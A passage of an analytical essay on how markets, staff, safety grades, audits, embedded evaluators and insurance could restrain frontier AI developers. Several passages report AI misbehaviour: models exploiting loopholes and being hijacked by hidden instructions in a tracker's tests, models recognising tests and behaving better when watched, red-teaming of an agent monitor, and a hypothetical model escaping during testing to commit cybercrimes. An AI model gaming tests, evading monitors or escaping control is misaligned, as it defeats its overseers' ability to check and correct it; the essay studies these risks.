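This fits the studies of pollution, in which investors mostly priced in legal costs. American companies faced few specific penalties for what their agents did. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others, but the White House otherwise favoured a voluntary accord under which companies would police themselves. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the commission, told KSL that "all that they're getting is grace from this government."

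Anthropic's share price later provided a small test of whether investors reward caution. Legal experts had told NPR that holding back a risky model could hurt the share price (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well it follows instructions and human values). The shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened.

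Investors may have welcomed the extra care, or they may have bought the shares because they expected more powerful models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that rumours had circulated over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, though Anthropic had not confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown. Gan's model also implies that the delay did little harm to Anthropic's chance of winning, since even a longer stop reduces a company's chance only slightly. One morning's trading in one company's shares is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

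OpenAI gave up more, at least for a time, by postponing its own share offering. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did so to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. His statement is the only evidence of that motive, and technology shares were falling, which gave any company a reason to wait.

### Pressure from staff

Employees can see careless work that customers never hear about, and skilled researchers are hard to replace. Losing them slows a firm down, whereas losing customers reduces what it stands to gain from winning the race. But if the researchers join a rival, the rival speeds up, and the industry as a whole may not slow down.

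The main claim that recruitment spreads good practice comes from the head of Anthropic, a company that benefits from it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

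This is a plausible account of how reputation could work, because a rival learns exactly which practice led it to lose a recruit. Amodei does not name the practices or the companies in that passage, so outsiders cannot check how often this happened or whether the interest led to any change. He also concedes that a careful company has more influence over its rivals when it is in the lead, but that taking the lead accelerates the field. The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research recently found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

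Staff can also put pressure on their employer by resigning publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that his company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to the Los Angeles Times, Amodei responded with an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and independent evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. The resignation may have prompted or hastened these steps, although Amodei presents them as part of a strategy he has followed since the company began.

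Investors bought Anthropic's shares even though the criticism continued through the share offering. Several prominent safety researchers broke with the company, and some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to using AI models to build their own successors. Days before the shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the first day of trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, and Coxon spoke to them.

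Less than two weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. This is a real diversion of effort, which the critics might have hoped for. Nolan reports that Amodei called the accompanying delay proactive and said no safety or security incident triggered it. Amodei could have said this whether or not the departures had influenced him.

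In October, three OpenAI researchers said that the company had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work." OpenAI replied that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Whichever account is right, the dispute gives other employees a reason to be careful about what they disclose, and the public then learns less from the people who know most. After resigning as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, David Robinson told KSL that company self-policing was "no substitute for hard law."

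NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees together hold $232 billion in equity, or about $44 million each on average, though some will hold far more than others. Employees with that much in company shares lose money if their criticism frightens investors. But once they can sell, many will be rich enough to resign without worrying about their next job. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first trading day.

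Employees might also use their influence against caution. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect Anthropic's public mission, can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but the founders and a majority of voting shareholders can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could join forces to neutralise it in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more safety tests.

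### Grading the companies

People without an employee's knowledge of a company can use published grades. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes such grades twice a year with the stated aim of "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey sent to each company. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators and gave letter grades, which the institute averaged on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

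| Company | Grade | Score | Change since winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | None |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Down |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | None |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Up |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Down |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | None |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Down |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | Down |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | New to the index |

The overall grade reflects a company's openness better than it reflects how well the company guards against catastrophe. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, where Anthropic earned a B+, and only four concern "existential safety", the category for catastrophic and uncontrollable AI. Anthropic and OpenAI led that category with a D+, Google DeepMind received a D, and everyone else failed. A customer who switches to the highest-ranked company is therefore still buying from one that the reviewers consider badly prepared.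 The panel is small, and not all its members are neutral academics. Sneha Revanur, for example, runs an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

If public grades put strong pressure on companies, the laggards should be catching up. Among the eight companies in both of the last two editions, only Meta received a higher grade in 2026, and four received lower ones. The gap was already widening in the previous edition, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025). Falling grades do not prove that the index had no effect, because companies might have behaved even worse without it, and reviewers may expect more from them as their models become more powerful.

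Meta's improvement is the most promising sign, but it may have been a response to the law. The reviewers credited Meta with publishing a more detailed safety framework, a document describing how a company will identify and limit dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute observes that five American developers published or updated such frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and European Union approached. The institute also found that the four highest-ranked companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

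Companies at the bottom of the table have found the index easy to ignore. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer its survey. Asked about coming last, Mistral said the framework did not suit its approach to building models, which users can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The index uses evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, so its grades do not reflect the resignations and disclosures of the following autumn.

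Grades also have little influence over customers whose priorities differ from the reviewers'. A large customer can reward a developer for removing restrictions as easily as for adding them. NDTV reports that the Pentagon banned Anthropic after disagreements over AI safety. The index describes Anthropic as having limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, though it also criticises the company's military work. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses and sought defence partnerships.

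Business customers may take more notice of faults that affect their own work. In December 2026, the AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker covering 17 tests of how models behave, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported. One test measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without completing its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 per cent of the time, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8 per cent of the time. Another test measures how often hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack a model. The rates ranged from 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 per cent for one of Nvidia's models.

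Differences this large could well affect what people buy, because a company that deploys an easily hijacked model puts its own data at risk. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, hopes these differences will start a "race to the top" on safety. The tracker is too new to show whether customers will switch. It also tests models that customers can already use. The incidents in Anthropic's prospectus, however, happened during the company's own security tests, which a buyer comparing finished products would have had no reason to examine.

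## Certification and outside audits

Customers can test a finished product, but they can't see how its maker behaved while building it. Someone has to inspect the company and report the findings in a form that outsiders can use. The most familiar form is a certificate. Certification has five parts: a standard that defines careful work, a test that measures it, an assessor with enough access to run the test, a published result, and withdrawal of the certificate if the firm later fails.

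Certification is most likely to fail because of the assessor. In the earlier example, a signal worth 4 did not separate careful firms from careless ones when a careless firm could fake the tests for 3. An honest assessor pushes the cost of faking back up. But firms commonly choose and pay their own assessors, so an assessor who fails too many clients can expect to lose business to one who fails fewer.

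### How much a certifier reveals

Even an honest certifier may publish very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied certifiers that discover a product's quality and then choose how much to reveal. In a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

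Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 10 and that customers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If the certifier passes every product and publishes no scores, certified products sell for 5, the average. Customers assume the worst about any product without the mark, so every firm will pay almost 5 to have it. If the certifier published exact scores instead, weak firms would gain nothing by paying. Its most profitable fee would be 2.5, only the better half of firms would pay, and it would earn a quarter of what it earns from a certificate that tells customers nothing. If some products were worse than useless, the certifier would refuse those, and customers would learn only that the certified products were not among them.

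Certifiers can also have a better motive for giving vague grades. *Coarse Grades* argues that pass marks can leave the public better informed than exact scores, because a middling firm may apply for a pass when it would avoid an unflattering score. Underwriters Laboratory, an American product-safety certifier, typically keeps its exact test results confidential. But a firm has little reason to improve once it has passed. Albano and Lizzeri (1997), in *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, find that how much a certifier discloses strongly affects the quality that firms choose to produce.

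Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, but that result depends on certifiers telling the truth. If firms can shop for an assessor who will lie, competition favours dishonest assessors. Customers also pay only for qualities that matter to them, so a certifier whose income depends on what customers will pay has little reason to measure the danger to third parties.

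### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution. As safeguards, the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and an audit firm could keep the same client for only three years in a row.

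Audit fees were too low to cover the work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They randomly selected about half of 473 factories for the new system. Each of these had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half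 earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old system. The table shows how many airborne particle readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

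Under the old system, 7 per cent of the auditors' particle readings were above the limit, compared with 59 per cent of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the reformed one, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement.

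Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the reformed system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

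The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected about one factory in ten from its utilities. A truthful report could therefore lead to a penalty far worse than a damaged reputation.

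The regulator was also the reason factories accepted auditors they had not chosen. The experiment is strong evidence that better incentives make auditors more honest, but it tested those incentives within a system of binding rules. A company seeking a voluntary certificate could refuse a randomly assigned auditor, or drop the certificate after a bad report. Because the researchers introduced the reforms together, they cannot say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own.

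### What AI certificates cover

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors check whether the company has policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its own performance. The company hires the certification body, as the factories in Gujarat hired their auditors. A company can pass without anyone independently measuring what its newest model can do, and the standard sets no level of danger at which training must stop.

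AIUC-1 comes closer to testing the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, created it for AI agents that businesses use. Assessors review an agent's safeguards and test it for failures such as leaking data or producing harmful output. The standard also calls for safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and weapons development. One of the company's founders, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic, and the Lloyd's of London insurance marketplace backs it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers often test AI systems themselves before selling cover, so they have a use for such a standard.

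An AIUC-1 certificate could help a business choose between customer-service agents, but it provides much less information about the race between frontier developers, because it applies to an agent in use and not to the models that a developer trains and runs privately. Neither standard limits how fast a company may develop its next model.

### Evaluators without a fee

Two of the best-known outside evaluators avoid the conflict of interest that comes from being paid by the companies they evaluate. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Neither issues a certificate that developers must have before releasing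 a model.

METR still needs access from companies, and they let it use their models for free. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of several developers, acknowledges that METR's work depends on strong relationships with companies and that this influenced the pilot's design. For example, METR offered companies a "silent exit option". Farhi, Lerner and Tirole identify the publicity that certifiers give to applications as a neglected part of certification. It matters here because, if a company can leave without an announcement, readers cannot tell whether an absent company withdrew because the review was going badly or never took part.

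The access can be worth the compromise. METR (2026) reported in March that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None seriously undermined the main claims in the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. A customer testing the model from outside could not have looked for these vulnerabilities.

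### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring "embedded evaluators" into their companies, with access comparable to an employee's. The White House accord that both signed that month also included a pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators. The first substantial arrangement followed on 15 October, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work.

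Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. METR can publish its findings without approval, though Anthropic can insist on redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly criticise those redactions as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

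Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will see more than SecureBio and can publish without approval. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the negotiations said Anthropic had become more open during them.

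Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners answer to a public authority and banks cannot choose different ones, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators. The scale also differs. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. His company works in the same field, but the concern is reasonable because METR has so much to read and must also design its own tests.

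The conflict over payment is clearest with Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will fund the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's criteria require an evaluator not to depend on it financially. Accenture may be large enough to meet that test, but it has other business with Anthropic to protect. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial ties to the laboratories they assess.

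METR's position is stronger, and it has already published an unwelcome conclusion. In August, Anthropic issued a report on the risk that AI would take over much of the work of developing AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration".

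METR published its review alongside a wider study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study began before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it, but it shows that a company can keep evidence it considers sensitive from being published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe the important redactions in general terms.

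Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup could show other developers how to go faster. This is a real risk of disclosure in a race, and showing the evidence privately to an evaluator avoids part of it. The public then has to trust the evaluator's judgement, which makes the choice of evaluator more important, and the company makes that choice.

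### Moving targets

The models METR reviewed were already out of date when it published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic had finished training two newer models, one in August or September and the other in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. In informal polls and interviews, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but the difference suggests that findings about one model may not hold for its successor.

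METR's study of Anthropic's research took about 11 weeks, which is longer than the average gap between those models. A test of a single model can be much shorter, but repeating even a short test for every new version takes time, and a company that waits for the results while its rivals don't loses that time in the race. ISO/IEC 42001 largely avoids this delay because it covers a company's procedures, which change more slowly than its models, but the same procedures may be adequate for one model and inadequate for the next. Evaluators who stay inside the company can follow the changes if there are enough evaluators, but their tests may stop working. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

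A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. The audits in Gujarat had a similar weakness because factories knew in advance when the auditor was coming. A factory could have switched on its pollution controls just for that day, which is one reason unannounced visits are useful. But a model may recognise a test even without notice, because the task is artificial.

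Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of real tasks but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see it misbehave in only 0.2 per cent of tests. More tests of the same kind would make their estimate more precise, but it would still be a tenth of the real rate. In its reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports, METR raised the concern that models' ability to recognise tests could weaken assessments of how well they follow human intentions, according to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, a machine-written summary.

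The nearest equivalent to an unannounced visit is to examine what models do during real work. For this, evaluators need records of ordinary use and confidence that the company's monitoring catches bad behaviour, which is why METR's three-week search for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring was useful. But even METR's embedded team cannot see customer data, so it cannot directly check much of what Anthropic's models do for customers.

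### Has an audit stopped a release?

No outside certificate or audit appears to have delayed or blocked the release of a frontier model. METR (2026) published its review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March, the month after Anthropic released the model. METR's review of part of another Anthropic risk report, from February, is dated 8 May on its website. Anthropic may have seen the findings earlier and responded privately, so the publication dates alone do not show that the reviews had no effect.

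The closest candidate is Anthropic's training delay, which Amodei announced less than four weeks after METR questioned whether the company had crossed its early warning threshold. METR's work may have influenced the delay, although Amodei called the decision proactive. Under the terms reported in October, METR can publish its findings but cannot hold back a model. Reuters reported that AI companies were presenting outside evaluators as a way to advance the technology safely without slowing it down.

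## Insurance as a price on danger

Insurers may have to pay for accidents caused by a customer's carelessness, so they have a financial reason to find out how careful their customers are. They can also charge careless customers more before any accident happens. Auditors may lack this incentive, because they can overlook a company's carelessness, keep the client and lose nothing.

Liability insurance pays the damages that a company owes to people it injures, so its price depends on what the law would make the company pay. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, whereas under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks reasonable. Suppose a strictly liable developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $20 billion loss. Its expected cost is $200 million a year, so an insurer that took over the whole risk would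 need to collect that much each year to break even, leaving aside expenses and profit. The developer pays this amount, called the fair premium, whether or not an accident happens. Halving the risk would cut the premium to $100 million, so the developer would gain from any precaution that halved the risk for less than $100 million a year.

If the insurer will pay no more than $50 million, the fair premium drops to $500,000 and halving the risk saves $250,000. An insurer collecting so little could not afford to keep half a dozen evaluators inside the company it insures, as METR does at Anthropic. In the race game with d = 5, a premium covering all the damage to outsiders lowered the upper threshold from 0.78 to about 0.13. A premium covering only 0.25 per cent of the damage ($50 million out of $20 billion) would lower it by 0.01. With so little cover, the premium gives almost no signal of how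 careful a developer is and almost no reason for it to take more care.

The developer bears the other $19.95 billion of the loss. If the company could pay that sum and takes the danger seriously, it stands to gain nearly $100 million a year by halving the risk, with or without insurance. A premium improves on liability only where that incentive is weak, for instance because the company could not pay or its managers don't believe the accident will happen.

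Even full cover might not slow a race. At Anthropic's revenue rate at the end of October 2026, $100 million was less than half a day's sales. Saving that much on premiums would justify many safeguards, but a company that expected to lose the lead through a long delay would pay the higher premium and carry on.

### Companies that cannot pay

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might order. A developer with the same 1 per cent risk of a $20 billion loss but only $5 billion in assets can lose at most $5 billion, so its expected cost is $50 million a year and halving the risk saves it $25 million. A precaution that halves the risk for $60 million would prevent $100 million of expected harm, but the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

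Full insurance would correct this, because the premium would fall by $100 million if the developer took the precaution. But the developer would not choose to pay $200 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. Insurance would therefore most improve the behaviour of the companies least likely to buy it, which is the usual argument for making it compulsory.

There is some evidence that requiring firms to cover the damage they may cause works. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to post bonds against the cost of environmental damage. Some small producers left the business, and environmental outcomes improved. The largest producers, which could already pay for the damage they caused, did not change how much they produced.

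Trout examined whether frontier developers are more like the small producers or the large ones. He used a loss of $20 billion because he estimated that no company can buy more commercial cover than that. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay that much, but he thought it might bankrupt many of the start-ups, possibly including Anthropic, which he valued at about $60 billion. He was surprised to conclude that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem.

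Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, which raised over $100 billion, strengthens that conclusion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, on revenue of $16.3 billion. But its operating expenses were only about $18 billion, judging from figures in CursDeGuvernare's *Prospectul de listare a Anthropic conține peste 90 de pagini*, so most of the loss did not come from running the business. Anthropic could probably pay $20 billion now, although it has promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power over the coming years.

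Anthropic could not rely on its market value to pay for a $1 trillion disaster, because that value is not cash and much of it would disappear after such an accident. Insurers could not cover the loss either, since it would take nearly all the spare capital of American property and casualty insurers, which Trout puts at about $1.1 trillion. The richest developers could therefore pay for losses well above the most that commercial insurance would cover.

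### Care that an insurer can see

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the company gains less from preventing a loss that someone else will pay for. Economists call this moral hazard. If an insurer charges the developer $200 million a year no matter how careful the developer is, halving the risk saves the developer nothing. If the insurer notices only half the improvement, the premium falls by $50 million, and the $60 million precaution is again not worth buying.

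Insurers can limit the problem by leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting its work, making cover conditional on certain safeguards, or refusing to pay a claim if the customer broke the conditions. They can also make accidents less likely for everyone. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. An article by the Institute for Law & AI explains that insurers have reason to do this because lower risks let them offer cheaper premiums and win customers, and because every accident they prevent after selling a policy saves them money.

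Car insurers can use millions of claims to check whether a safety measure works. Insurers of frontier developers would have almost nothing to check against, because a clean record is as little help to them as it is to customers in judging the risk of rare catastrophes. Suppose five developers each have a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe every year. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years is 61 per cent. If all five halved their risk, it would be 78 per cent. Insurers would have to rely on inspections and models of the risk instead of past claims, and would face the same difficulties as the evaluators who test AI systems now.

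### Trout's case for compulsory insurance

Trout, who works for an AI insurer, asks when buying insurance reduces overall harm compared with liability alone. How much insurance could reduce harm depends on what is distorting companies' decisions. The causes he considers include inability to pay for damages, races for market share, overconfidence, and the hope of a government rescue. Whether insurance reduces harm in practice depends on whether insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard they create.

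Trout classifies accidents by who suffers and how often they happen. The examples below are his.

| | Customers suffer | Outsiders suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a model's faulty advice | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work |
| Rare, with losses above $100 million | A coding agent's mistake shuts down a client's main platform | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes |

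He sees the most potential for insurance in rare accidents that hurt outsiders, where pressure from customers is weakest and managers have no recent accidents to remind them of the danger. People tend to treat very small probabilities as zero, and a manager who expects to change jobs in a few years may never see the accident. Insurers, however, study rare losses as part of their business. European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, which gives them a reason to examine their customers' worst cases too.

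Insurance could also encourage safety research. A developer that pays for a safety discovery gets only part of the benefit if its rivals can copy it, whereas an insurer that covered all of them would gain from every accident the discovery prevented. Trout does not expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI, but he thinks they might fund work on testing for dangerous capabilities or controlling untrustworthy agents.

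Trout concedes that if insurers only charged fair premiums, they would not correct the distortions caused by the rewards of moving first, because each developer would face the same trade-off between cost and benefit as before. The contest for the prize would remain, as in Gan's model. Insurers would have to act through the conditions they set. An insurer that covers several rivals gains nothing from one of them winning, so it can insist on safeguards that none of them would adopt alone. Trout expects this to produce a minimum standard of safety, which could still be lower than the ideal.

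An insurer's conditions influence a developer only if the developer needs the policy, which is one reason Trout wants the law to require insurance against catastrophes. He also wants a single specialised insurer to cover the few major developers, so that a developer that disliked its conditions could not switch to a more lenient insurer, as factories in Gujarat could switch to more lenient auditors. He would prefer this insurer to be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. Each developer would then help pay for its rivals' accidents and vote on the standards they must meet. Trout would bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they insure, because the company would still bear the risk itself.

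Much of the restraint in this scheme would come from the law. If a developer cannot operate without insurance and only one insurer sells it, that insurer can stop the developer by refusing to cover it, much as a licensing authority could. The mutual would also have very few members to share a loss. After a $20 billion catastrophe, five equal members would each have to pay $4 billion, unless the mutual had bought insurance of its own. Because the members would own the insurer, they could agree on lax standards as easily as strict ones, or set conditions that kept out new competitors.

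Trout's employer makes a broader case for insurance in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which Trout co-wrote. It compares AI insurance to the fire insurance of Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia, which rewarded safer building. In his paper, Trout is more cautious about what companies will buy voluntarily. He sees insurers already starting to cover ordinary product failures and finds little reason for governments to intervene there, but he does not expect adequate cover for catastrophes without a mandate.

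### The warning from cyber insurance

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, is much less hopeful. It draws its lessons from cybersecurity. Insurance against hacking is the obvious test of the idea, because insurers lose money when their customers have poor security and so have a strong reason to improve it.

Schwarcz's earlier work with Kenneth Abraham helps explain why that reason may not be enough. In Trout's summary, sceptics such as Abraham and Schwarcz point to insurers that failed to coordinate with one another, set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking. If one insurer spends $10 million a year inspecting a developer and another sends it a questionnaire, the second can charge about $10 million less. If the accident they insure against happens once in a century, the cheaper insurer could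 look like the better business for decades.

Insurers can also make it harder to learn from accidents. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022), by Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods, describes how lawyers often lead the investigation after a company is hacked. They may discourage technical experts from putting their findings in writing, because the company's opponents in court could obtain a written report. This can reduce what the company and its insurer pay, but it leaves other companies less able to avoid the same mistake.

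In the 2010s, several insurers found that their ordinary property and casualty policies exposed them to losses from hacking that they had never priced. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, gives an example with worse consequences. Before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers guaranteed complex mortgage investments that they did not understand, and their guarantees made those investments more attractive to buyers. The same could happen with AI if customers took an insurance policy as proof that a system was safe when the insurer had misjudged it.

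Trout accepts that insurers often fail in these ways, and calls cooperation between them the exception. He proposes changing the market they work in. A single insurer has no competitor to undercut it, and with only a few customers it can study each one closely. He also favours strict liability for a narrow class of catastrophes. A company that must pay whether or not it was careless has less to gain from hiding evidence of carelessness, though it might still hide that evidence from its insurer to avoid a higher premium.

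The two sides are closer than they first appear. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that liability and insurance can substitute for regulation, and Trout expects insurance to restrain frontier developers only if legislators require it and shape the market. The record of cyber insurance is strong evidence against relying on ordinary competition among insurers, but weaker evidence against a compulsory mutual, which is a very different kind of insurer.

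One idea from 2026 could also encourage concealment. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, suggested that insurance could help enforce the voluntary accord that leading companies signed in September. If staff reported a safety problem internally under the accord, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny cover to the company's directors, Hindustan Times reported. The risk of losing cover would give directors a stronger reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to discourage anyone from reporting it.

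### What insurers were selling in 2026

Insurance policies for AI risks were far smaller than the losses that developers might cause. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offered up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025 and was considering setting aside investors' money to insure itself. The table shows what each amount of cover would be worth as an incentive if a developer had a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $20 billion loss.

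| Maximum payout | Fair premium | Yearly saving from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million (Munich Re's policy) | $0.5 million | $0.25 million |
| $300 million (OpenAI's cover in 2025) | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| $20 billion (Trout's commercial maximum) | $200 million | $100 million |

The first two policies would carry higher premiums and be more useful against smaller, more likely losses. A developer with a 10 per cent chance of a $50 million claim would pay $5 million for Munich Re's cover and save half of that by halving the risk. Small policies can therefore reward developers for preventing everyday failures, which customers already put some pressure on them to avoid.

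Developers did not buy more cover at least partly because insurers did not offer it. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said in an article carried by Hindustan Times that the largest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth." He sells such insurance, so he has an interest in describing strong demand.

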